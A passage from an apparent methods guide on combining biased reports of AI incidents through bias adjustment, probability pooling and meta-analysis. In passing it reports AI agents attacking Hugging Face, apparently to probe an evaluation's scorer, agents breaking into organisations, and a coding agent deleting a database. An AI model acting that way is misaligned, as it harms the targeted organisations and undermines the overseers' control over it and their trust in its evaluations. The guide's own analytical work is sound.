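The threat stops working near the top of the range, because nobody can claim more than 100 incidents. Above 80, the official learns only that the number is between 80 and 100. Even so, the typical error over the whole range is 2.6. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who each speak once can never reveal the truth completely, but that a longer debate with rebuttals may do so. Consulting opposed experts also helps only if at least one of them is not an extremist, meaning one whose bias is too large for the range of possible answers.

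Real reporters break most of these assumptions. A company that learns of deleted files through complaints doesn't know the true number, so even its honest answer contains noise. A second source with the same bias can then help a little by averaging out some of the noise, but the shared bias remains. The official's threshold of 20 also depended on knowing exactly how biased the campaigner was, which nobody knows in practice.

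Other departures from the model help the estimator. Reporters can produce logs, and a false statement in a filing can lead to a lawsuit. But reporters who seem opposed may benefit from the same answer. A company that wants to impress investors and a campaigner who wants stricter rules can both gain from describing an AI system as extremely powerful. The most useful second source has a real interest in the opposite answer, can see the same records and has had a chance to reply.

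### Trusting statements against interest

Courts and historians often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. This makes sense when the question is whether an event happened. If a company would admit a real incident 30% of the time and mistakenly announce a nonexistent one 1% of the time, its admission multiplies the odds that the incident is real by 30. If a rival would allege a real incident 60% of the time and a nonexistent one 20% of the time, the rival's allegation multiplies those odds by only 3.

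The rule is much weaker for counts. A company that admits to 25 cases still has a reason to stop looking for a 26th. The admission supports a lower limit of 25 but doesn't show that the count is complete.

A reporter's interest is also easy to misjudge. An early admission can pre-empt a worse story or earn the company a reputation for honesty. It may also do the company less harm when a competitor has just admitted something similar. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at three organisations shortly after OpenAI had acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. Such an admission is still good evidence, but a likelihood ratio of 30 may be too high.

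Warnings in company filings usually aren't admissions, though they can look like them. Allmendinger and colleagues quote a Conference Board finding that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025. They also cite research in which share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, so a general warning may serve the company's interest. Companies also seldom update these warnings to reflect an incident. Of 845 cases in which the filings described the type of risk both before and after the incident, the relevant passage stayed the same in 378 and changed only in unspecific ways in 368.

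### Treating opposed parties as bounds

Another common rule is that the truth lies between two opponents' figures. If a company reports 3 cases per million sessions and a campaigner reports 12, the reader assumes the true rate is between 3 and 12. This is correct only if the company's total error (bias plus noise) is negative and the campaigner's is positive.

The true rate can easily fall outside the range between the company's figure and the campaigner's. Suppose the company typically reports 0.8 times the true rate and the campaigner 1.25 times, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural-log scale. Each figure is on the expected side of the truth 71% of the time, so the two enclose it only 51% of the time. If the biases are much larger, say a factor of two in each direction, the figures enclose the truth 92% of the time, but they then typically differ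 by a factor of four, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

Both figures can fall on the same side of the true rate if they share an error. A company that counts complaints and a campaigner who collects angry posts will both miss developers who never noticed that a file was gone. In the running example, a user group might cite the survey's rate of 12 to attack Company B's rate of 3, but the outside auditors' rate of 20 is higher than both.

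Taking the midpoint makes matters worse because it rewards exaggeration. If the company lowers its figure from 3 to 1, the midpoint falls from 7.5 to 6.5, even though there is no new evidence about deleted files.

### A procedure for adjusting biased reports

Instead of relying on such rules, an estimator can correct each report for its likely bias and widen its range to reflect doubt about the correction. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a procedure for this in medicine. They had eight studies of an injection that prevents some pregnant women from forming antibodies against their baby's blood. Only one was a randomised trial, and the doses and patients often differed from those that mattered for British policy. Their procedure has eight steps:

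1. Define the target question.
2. For each study, write a short protocol for an idealised version, which measures what the researchers intended to measure without any flaws.
3. Compare the actual study with the idealised one to find its internal biases, such as patients who dropped out.
4. Compare the idealised study with the target question to find its external biases, such as a different dose.
5. Have several assessors agree on a list of the flaws. Each assessor then works alone and marks a range for the effect of each flaw, such that the true effect is twice as likely to be inside the range as outside it. This is a 67% range.
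6. Convert each range to logarithms. Its midpoint is the expected bias μ, and half its width is the standard deviation σ.
7. Correct the study's estimate and its variance with the formulas below.
8. Combine the assessors' results for each study by taking medians, and then pool the studies.

If s is the standard error from sampling alone, and the biases are independent, the formulas are

adjusted log estimate = log of reported estimate − sum of the μ's

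adjusted variance = s² + sum of the σ²'s

These formulas apply to biases that shift the logarithm by the same amount whatever the true value is. A company that misses 60% of cases has this kind of bias, since the rate it reports is always 0.4 times the true rate. Turner and colleagues use another formula for biases that grow with the effect of the treatment, such as those caused by a higher dose.

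The adjustment changed their estimate only slightly but made it much less certain. Before the adjustment, the injection appeared to multiply the odds of forming antibodies by 0.28, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.46. Afterwards the figure was 0.25, with a range of 0.11 to 0.56, and the variance of its logarithm had almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision, because its large sample had made its result look very exact without correcting its flaws. Similarly, a company's count of complaints from millions of sessions looks very exact, but the number of sessions doesn't correct the flaws in the count.

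A small team can do this work, but it takes time. Turner and colleagues needed about two hours per assessor for each study, half of it for preparation, and one person needed at least three more hours to fill in the checklist. They think four or five assessors are enough.

### Adjusting the two companies' rates

In the running example, Companies A and B report 2 and 3 deletions per million sessions. Ideally, their reports would include every deletion of a file that the developer wanted to keep. But the companies learn of deletions only when customers complain, and they have little incentive to search for more. Suppose the assessors conclude that each company detects 40% of these deletions, with a 95% range of 20% to 80%.

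Dividing by 0.4 raises the rates to 5 and 7.5. On the log scale, 20% and 80% are both 0.69 away from 40%, so the standard deviation of the bias is 0.69/1.96, or 0.35. Each company's sampling error was 0.2, so the new standard error is √(0.2² + 0.35²), or 0.41. The 95% range runs from the adjusted rate divided by 2.2 to the adjusted rate times 2.2.

| | Reported rate | 95% range from sampling alone | Adjusted rate | 95% range after adjustment |
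|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 5 | 2.3 to 11.1 |
| Company B | 3 | 2.0 to 4.4 | 7.5 | 3.4 to 16.6 |

Company B's interval depends heavily on how much probability the elicited range is meant to cover. Turner and colleagues ask for 67% ranges because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones. If 20% to 80% were a 67% range, the interval would be 1.8 to 31. Assessors who hold the view in the table would mark a 67% range of about 28% to 57%.

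The adjustment reduces the gap between Company A and the auditors from tenfold to fourfold, which is still about three standard errors on the log scale. Perhaps the audited teams had unusual trouble, or the companies detect an even smaller share of incidents than the assessors believe. Lowering the detection rate until the companies agree with the auditors would be a mistake, because the audit would then determine all three rates. Turner and colleagues likewise say that assessors must not base their judgement of a bias on the study's result.

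If both companies depend on the same kind of complaint, they probably miss the same share of cases. The same uncertain adjustment then applies to both, so an error in it moves both rates together. The geometric mean of the adjusted rates is 6.1. Treating the two detection rates as independent would give a 95% range of 3.5 to 10.8. With a single shared detection rate, the range is 2.9 to 12.9, and the two companies are equivalent to only 1.14 independent sources. Even a hundred such companies could not narrow the range to less than a factor of two either way. The comparison between the companies still holds, because B's rate is 1.5 times A's whatever the shared detection rate is.

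Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across studies but don't model the correlation, so they say the studies should get less weight than their calculation gives them.

### Bias in the analyst's own judgements

One objection is that this adjustment replaces the reporter's bias with the analyst's. An analyst who distrusts technology companies might put the detection rate at 20%, which would raise Company B's rate to 15, while one who admires them might choose 80% and get 3.75. This fourfold difference comes entirely from opinion, since the data are identical. The four assessors of the medical studies were the authors themselves. Their separate judgements led to similar results, between 0.25 and 0.31, but colleagues who have discussed the same checklist may share a mistake.

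Leaving a report unadjusted is also a judgement. Using Company B's rate of 3 with only its sampling error means assuming that every customer who loses a file complains. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption if they had to write it down. An explicit adjustment lets a critic replace 40% with another number and see what changes. The estimator can also hide the results from the assessors while they judge the flaws, and publish each assessor's estimate beside the combined one.

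Data can replace some of the opinion. In medicine, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to compare experts' judgements of bias with evidence from large collections of past trials in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*. A related project, *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, aims to combine the judgements with the evidence. For AI incidents, an estimator could check a sample of the company's own logs. If auditors found 50 deletions among Company B's customers, and 20 were in its complaints file, the detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 28% to 54%. Company B's adjusted range would narrow from 3.4–16.6 to 4.5–12.6.

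The objection remains strong when no such check is possible and the conclusion depends on the adjustment. If a regulator would act at a rate of 10 per million or higher, the distrustful analyst's 15 and the admiring analyst's 3.75 lead to opposite decisions. The estimator should then publish both and explain that the data are insufficient to choose between them.

### Accounts of the Hugging Face incident

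Organisations with very different interests gave accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the victim and had reason to show that it noticed the intrusion quickly. OpenAI, which was testing the AI agents responsible, faced possible liability and damage to its reputation. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, published their own investigations. Their reputations depend on independence, although they often need AI companies to grant them access for their work.

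METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were present and about 700 joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives similar totals in its coverage of the reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood.

This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate counts would be. Hugging Face could record what reached its own systems, but the agents' messages and reasoning arose inside OpenAI's evaluation, so any count of the agents present must rely on OpenAI's records. If some of those records were missing, every count would be wrong in the same way. METR and Redwood are also a stronger check on OpenAI if they could publish without its approval and choose which logs to read than if OpenAI selected the logs or could remove passages.

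| Question | Account | Could pooling settle a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were present? | About 1,200 | No, complete logs would |
| How many took part? | About 700 | Yes, for borderline cases under a common definition |
| What was the main motive? | METR: to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked | Partly, as a judgement by several independent readers |
| When did staff first see signs? | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI by 20 July | No, each company's dated alerts would |

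Pooling reports is most useful for estimating how many agents took part. Some agents may have contributed a great deal and others may only have read a message, so two careful investigators could reach different totals from the same logs. If they agree on what counts as taking part and code the agents independently, the methods for combining imperfect coders' judgments apply.

The agents' motive is harder to establish. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to understand the scoring, rather than to steal the test answers. Another investigator might read the same messages differently, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. A panel could estimate how likely each explanation is, but with some 700 agents involved, there may be no single answer for the whole group. It would be better to estimate the share of agents for which each motive was the main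 one.

The dates don't conflict, because they mark different events. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Averaging the disclosure and attribution dates to get 18 July is therefore meaningless. Each is only the latest possible date for the first signs at that company. Staff may have seen an alert earlier without understanding it, and both companies have mixed incentives about admitting this, because an early alert makes their monitoring look good but their response look slow.

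## Combining probability judgements

Some disputes about an incident are about a yes-or-no question. Suppose a coding agent deleted a customer database while its permissions were set wrongly. Five investigators estimate the probability that the model was to blame, meaning that the deletion would have happened even with the correct permissions. Their estimates are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The combined estimate can range from 0.70 to 0.997, depending on the pooling rule.

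### The rules and what they assume

Several of the rules use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 90% has 2.20.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it assumes about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 0.70 | All judges have the same evidence, and a few may be far off |
| Mean | Average the probabilities | 0.74 | All have the same evidence, and their errors balance out on the probability scale |
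| Log-odds average | Average the log-odds and convert back | 0.76 | All have the same evidence, and their errors balance out on the log-odds scale |
| Extremized average | Multiply the average log-odds by 1.5 and convert back | 0.85 | Each judge has some evidence that the others lack |
| Bayesian product of odds | Multiply the five odds, p/(1 − p) | 0.997 | Each judge has entirely separate evidence, and the probability before any evidence was 50% |

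The last three rules are versions of one formula:

pooled log-odds = L₀ + k × (average log-odds − L₀)

L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any evidence about the case. At a base rate of 50%, L₀ is zero. The factor *k* is 1 for the log-odds average, 1.5 for the extremized average here, and 5 (the number of judges) for the product of odds.

One very confident judge can dominate the log-odds average. If the investigator who said 0.9 had said 0.999, the log-odds average would rise from 0.76 to 0.89, while the mean would rise only from 0.74 to 0.76. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the estimator must replace it with something lower. Replacing it with 99% gives a pooled probability of 0.83, while 99.99% gives 0.93. Researchers have used both limits. It is better to ask the judge what would change their mind, and to choose the limit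 before seeing the answers.

### Overlapping evidence decides the answer

Each calculation in the table is correct under its own assumptions, so the estimator has to find out what evidence each investigator has. Suppose all five read the same incident report, which alone would justify a probability of 0.7, and each also examined a different log. The report raised the odds to 7:3, or 2.33. The logs seen by the two investigators who said 0.7 left the odds unchanged. The log seen by the one who said 0.6 multiplied the odds by 0.64, and the other two logs multiplied them by 1.71 and 3.86. Counting the report and each log once gives odds of 2.33 × 0.64 × 1.71 × 3.86, or 9.9, and a probability of 0.91.

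Now suppose the investigators had no separate logs and differ only because they read the same report more or less generously. Their differences contain no information about the cause, and 0.76 is a reasonable answer. The five numbers are the same in both situations. An estimator who publishes 0.997 expects to be wrong in one such case out of 295, but will be wrong in about one out of four if the evidence justifies only 0.76.

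In a simple model where all judges' evidence is equally strong and normally distributed, the right *k* is the effective number of sources, as defined in the discussion of shared error. For five judges, a *k* of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. A correlation of 0.9 gives a pooled probability of 0.77, and one of 0.25 gives 0.94. Because the result depends so much on the correlation, asking each investigator to list the documents they used, and which of these changed their estimate most, is more useful than refining the average.

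### Extremizing from the base rate

Forecasters often describe extremizing as moving a probability away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that it should move away from the base rate, and use rain in Phoenix, Arizona, as an example. It rains there on about 10% of days, so forecasts of 30% and 40% both point to unusually wet weather. Extremizing their average of 35% by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 28% when the reference point is 50%, but raises it to 54% when the reference point is 10%.

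The base rate matters just as much for the deleted database. If the model is to blame in 80% of similar incidents, an average of 0.76 means the investigators' evidence points slightly toward the permissions. Extremizing by 1.5 lowers the result to 0.73, and treating the five judgements as independent evidence lowers it to 0.53. Nobody has a reliable base rate for the causes of AI incidents, so anyone who extremizes should show the result for several base rates.

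When forecasters share evidence, it can even be right to move their average toward the base rate, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. In their example, two analysts start with no idea how often borrowers default, and each sees the records of two loans. Under a standard rule, the probability that the next borrower defaults is (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2). An analyst who saw two defaults says 3/4, one who saw a single default says 1/2, and their average is 0.625. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 4/6, or 0.667. But if they had one loan in common, they saw only three loans between them, with two defaults, and the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6.

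The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that the method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases in real data, depending on the data set. It did so much more often when the individual probabilities fell on both sides of the base rate. An estimator who sees such a split should hesitate to extremize.

### Why extremizing works in forecasting tournaments

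Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. Researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better.

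*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average forecast was too cautious. First, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the best possible estimate is 0.99, a judge can err upward by only 0.01 but downward by 0.99, so errors pull the mean toward the middle. Second, sensible judges hold back because they know they lack some of the evidence. If everyone says 0.6 based on different facts, someone with all the facts could be much more confident.

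The median helps separate these explanations, because the limited scale does not affect it as long as upward and downward errors are equally likely. Baron and colleagues looked for the factor that would have given the best scores on 80 questions from the tournament's first year.

| Group and average | Best factor | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
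| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The median needed less correction than the mean, and experts' judgements needed less than other people's, as the explanation predicts. But Baron and colleagues chose each factor and measured its benefit on the same questions, so the reductions are probably somewhat optimistic. Some questions had such surprising outcomes that the best factor for them alone was negative. The factors for the mean also can't be used on the log-odds average. It already avoids most of the distortion from the limited scale, so applying 2.43 would correct for that distortion twice.

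In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) worked with log-odds directly and estimated a single factor from the forecasts of over 1,300 experts. A forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that this factor is a free parameter, which an analyst can choose to suit the data. Resolved questions limit that freedom in a tournament, but nothing limits it for a single AI incident whose cause may never be known.

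Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, derived the amount of extremizing from how much evidence the judges share. In a coin-flip example, the best combined probability is 2/3 if the judges have seen the same evidence and 4/5 if they have seen different evidence. More generally, suppose each of *N* judges knows a share δ of everything that determines the outcome, any two of them have a proportion λ of their knowledge in common, and the group together knows a share δ′. The typical factor is then

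N / [1 + (N − 1)λ] × √[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ′)]

The factor applies to probits, which are similar to log-odds. For two judges who each know 30% of the relevant information, the factor is 2.6 if their knowledge doesn't overlap, 1.5 if half of it does, 1.08 if 90% does and 1 if they know the same things. The factor for a particular question can be far from the typical one. The model also assumes that judges use their evidence without error, so all disagreement must come from different evidence, which is doubtful when five people interpret the same incident report.

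### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these sources of disagreement. It illustrates its model with a game in which forecasters predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 0.25. One who learns that the first toss was heads should say 0.5, and one who learns that it was tails should say 0. The variation in these answers is information because it tracks the outcome.

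A forecaster who wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time is biased, and without further evidence will put the probability of two heads at 0.36. Noise arises when a forecaster treats an irrelevant fact as relevant. Suppose someone learns the results of two tosses and thinks that both count in the game, when only one does. They give a probability of 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Their answers have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is covariance with the outcome and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

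For the tournament, the researchers estimated the average level of each component from forecasts made 30 days before the answers became known. In most of their comparisons, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by about 50%, while removing bias and adding the missing information would each have cut it by roughly 25%. Training designed to correct biases worked mostly by reducing noise. Among people who worked alone, the reduction in noise improved the score by 6.2% and the reduction in bias improved it by 0.8%. The top 2% of forecasters, whom the project placed in elite teams, had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. Noise reduction was again the largest part of the difference.

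Those proportions probably don't apply to AI incidents. People in the tournament gained nothing from a particular outcome, whereas a company's engineers may all prefer to blame the customer's settings, so bias could be a much larger share of the error. In the model, overconfidence counts as noise, and "bias" means only that probabilities are too high or too low on average. Fitting the model requires many questions with known answers, so nobody can tell from the five judgements about the database how much of their spread is noise.

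In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) later applied the model to pooling rules. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 because the average was too close to 0.5 and lost some information, for a net gain of 0.05. Averaging probits avoided most of the 0.02 loss.

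The regularized Bayesian aggregator, the study's best statistical rule overall, drew on all three components. It estimates how much of the disagreement among judges reflects different information and usually extremizes accordingly. But it did worse than the plain probit average when the researchers formed groups of ten almost entirely from members of the same team, who could discuss each other's forecasts. The rule still treated some of the disagreement as private information, although nearly all of it was noise. Investigators who have read the same two reports and discussed them resemble those teams more than they resemble separate volunteers.

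### Asking what the other judges will say

No formula for the five numbers can solve this problem in general. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) cites a proof that, in the worst case, no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee a lasting improvement over the estimate one had before consulting anyone. The paper also gives an example in which one additional question allows perfect pooling. Two practical methods require every judge to predict the others' answers.

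Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed "surprisingly popular" voting in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, and the method selects it even if most people vote yes.

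Suppose that 100 engineers vote on what caused the database deletion. Sixty blame the model and on average predict that 80% will do so. Forty blame the permissions, perhaps because they know of a recent change to the settings, and predict that 70% will blame the model. The average prediction is that 76% will blame the model (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%), but only 60% do. The permissions got 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 24%, so the method selects the permissions as the cause.

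Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried it on football games, basketball games and US elections whose results were still unknown. When they used only judges with proven expertise, the method did slightly better than other rules, so its advantage seems smaller for future events.

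The method fails when members of a minority know, for reasons unrelated to the truth, that few people agree with them. Suppose 20% of users believe that a company deleted their files on purpose and correctly expect 20% to agree, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The method also needs many voters, since one vote among five investigators changes an answer's share by 20 percentage points. Finally, it selects an answer without giving its probability.

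Pivoting, from Asa Palley and Jack Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), produces a number. A judge's own estimate uses shared and private evidence, but to guess what others will say, the judge has to rely more on the shared part. The gap between the average estimate and the average guess therefore shows in which direction the private evidence points. The simplest version of the method adds that gap to the average:

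pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about the others)

If the five investigators average 0.74 and on average expect the others to average 0.71, the pivoted estimate is 0.77. To see why this helps, suppose the shared evidence alone suggests 0.68, the private evidence averages 0.80, and each investigator weights the two equally, so their estimates average 0.74. Each investigator expects the others' private evidence to agree with their own overall estimate, so their guesses about the others average 0.71, halfway between 0.68 and 0.74. The best estimate would count the shared evidence once and each of the five private pieces once, which gives (0.68 + 5 × 0.80)/6 = 0.78. Pivoting closes most of the gap between 0.74 and 0.78, and nobody needs to know which evidence was shared.

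Palley and Soll ran three experiments, one in which they controlled the shared and private information and two with realistic forecasts. They concluded that the simple version can significantly outperform the average. Its main weakness is that people are poor at guessing what others think. If the estimates and the guesses contain independent noise of equal size, pivoting multiplies the variance from noise by five. If people assume that everyone agrees with them, their guesses will average about 0.74, and pivoting will change nothing. Pivoting can also give impossible results. For example, an average estimate of 0.95 and an average guess of 0.88 produce a probability of 1.02. With only a handful of investigators, a large gap between the two averages is best treated as a reason to ask what private evidence they have.

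### Weighting judges by their past performance

If some experts are better judges than others, they should get more weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), uses calibration questions to measure how good each expert is. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

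With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest value. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. If *N* is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of answers in range *i* and pᵢ the share expected there, the test uses

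2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with 3, 7, 8 and 2 answers in the four ranges scores 0.27. One with five in each range, so that half of the answers fall outside the expert's 90% intervals, scores 0.00014.

The model multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts below a chosen calibration threshold get no weight. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, one or two experts often receive nearly all the weight.

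Such weights need to be tested on new questions, because they will look good on the ones used to calculate them. In 2008 Robert Clemen recalculated the weights for 14 studies, leaving out one calibration question at a time and predicting its answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur 21% of the time by chance. Cooke objected that the test is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that question.

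Abigail Colson and Cooke answered with a larger test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. On calibration alone, the performance-weighted estimates scored about 75% as high as the equally weighted ones, but they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore prefer equal weights.

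Performance weights also don't correct for overlapping evidence. If the investigator who said 0.9 had the best record and received half the weight, with the other four sharing the rest equally, the mean would rise from 0.74 to 0.80. If all five had relied on the same misleading report, this weighting would move the estimate further in the wrong direction.

### Calibration questions for AI incidents

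Good calibration questions require the same skill as the question of interest. Past incidents whose causes later became clear can supply them. For example, the owner of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer eventually published its instructions, so judges could estimate from the early posts alone how likely it was that the instructions had called for the attack. But people who follow AI news will remember the answer, and a language model used as a judge may have been trained on it. Resolved cases also tend to have good logs, and a judge who diagnoses them well may do no better than others when the evidence is thin.

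Judges can't answer a forecasting question by remembering the result. For example, they could predict how many entries the AI Incident Database will add over the next three months. The answer would be known soon, but the question tests whether judges understand how incidents are reported and how the database is edited, not whether they can find the cause of an incident.

Staged incidents would be closest to the question about the deleted database. An organiser could run a coding agent in a test environment with faulty permissions, collect sessions in which it deleted a file it should have kept, and rerun each one many times with the correct permissions. The main cause is the model if the agent still deletes the file in 18 of 20 repeats, and the permissions if it never does. The judges would see only the original logs. Staged cases are tidier than real ones. A company could also prepare its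 staff for them, so someone with no stake in the result should create them.

The number of questions is a more serious limit. Suppose two judges' true average Brier scores differ by 0.05, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The judges would have to answer about 60 questions before the 95% margin of error shrank to 0.05. Few panels on AI incidents will answer that many, so small differences between judges' scores are a poor basis for unequal weights.

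Two studies explore other ways to weight forecasters. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines language models' forecasts using linear and log-odds pools, with coefficients learned from past forecasts. This is practical for models because they can answer hundreds of resolved questions, but the coefficients suit the questions and models they were learned from. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores the written reasons people gave in forecasting tournaments. The score's correlation with forecast accuracy averaged 0.16, compared with 0.05 for older text measures and 0.03 for word count. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy, so a well-argued explanation is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. Investigators' written reasons are still worth collecting because they reveal which investigators relied on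 the same report.

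## Combining reported rates with meta-analysis

A reported rate comes from a count, so it usually has a stated sampling error, unlike a probability judgement. Meta-analysis uses these errors to combine the results of separate studies. Most of its methods come from medicine, where researchers pool trials of the same treatment. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, publishes the standard handbook. Its chapter on pooling is Deeks, Higgins and colleagues' *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (2026).

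In the running example, the reported rates, converted to deletions per million sessions, are 2 from Company A, 3 from Company B, 12 from a survey and 20 from an outside audit. Each rate is based on 25 cases, so its natural logarithm has a standard error of 0.2. The calculations below use logarithms because the counting error is then the same for all four rates.

### One true rate or several

The common-effect model assumes that all sources measured the same true rate and that only chance separates their results. It weights each log rate yᵢ by its precision:

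pooled log rate = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the standard error of source *i*, and the pooled value has a standard error of 1/√Σwᵢ. The four weights are equal in the example, so the pooled log rate is the simple average, 1.818. This converts back to 6.2 per million. The standard error of the pooled log rate is 0.2/√4, or 0.1, which gives a 95% interval of 5.1 to 7.5 per million.

That interval is narrow, but it overlaps none of the four reports' own ranges. It falls between Company B's range, which ends at 4.4, and the survey's, which starts at 8.1.

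The random-effects model lets each source have its own true rate. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, write it in two levels:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²) and θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

In a random-effects model, each source's reported log rate yᵢ varies around its true value θᵢ because of sampling error. The true values vary around a centre μ with standard deviation τ, which measures heterogeneity, the spread that sampling error doesn't explain. Each source is weighted by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), where sᵢ is the standard error of yᵢ, so a large τ makes the weights nearly equal even when some sources have far more data. If τ is zero, the model is identical to the common-effect model.

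Analysts often choose the common-effect model when it doesn't fit. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them. Deeks and colleagues warn against choosing the model based on a statistical test. Analysts should ask beforehand whether a single true rate is plausible, and it isn't plausible across two companies' products, a sample of developers and a few audited teams.

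### Measuring the spread

The usual test statistic, Q, is the sum of the reports' squared distances from the common-effect average, each divided by that report's sampling variance (0.04 here).

| Source | Rate | Log rate | Distance from 1.818 | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 0.693 | −1.125 | 31.6 |
| Company B | 3 | 1.099 | −0.720 | 12.9 |
| Survey | 12 | 2.485 | 0.667 | 11.1 |
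| Outside audit | 20 | 2.996 | 1.178 | 34.7 |

The total is 90. If the sources disagreed only because of sampling error, Q would average *k* − 1 for *k* sources, which is 3 here, and would exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time.

I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example, I² is 97%, so nearly all the variation between the reports comes from something other than chance. A negative I² counts as zero.

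The between-source variance τ² measures how much the true log rates vary between sources. When all the standard errors are equal, it is the variance of the observed log rates minus the sampling variance, or 1.205 − 0.04 = 1.165. τ is therefore 1.08, so a source one standard deviation from the centre has a true rate about three times the central rate or about a third of it.

When studies have unequal standard errors, the estimate of the between-study variance, τ², depends on the method. For a set of acupuncture trials in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2024), the older DerSimonian-Laird method gives a τ² of 1.43 and restricted maximum likelihood gives 2.82. Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood by default.

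I² depends on how much data each source has as well as how much the sources differ, though people often read it as a measure of the differences alone. Suppose four other reports gave 5.5, 5.7, 6.6 and 6.9 per million, each based on 2,500 cases instead of 25. Their log rates would be a tenth as far apart as in the running example and their standard errors a tenth as large, so Q would again be 90 and I² 97%. In the running example the highest rate is ten times the lowest, but here it would be only about 25% higher, a difference that would change few decisions.

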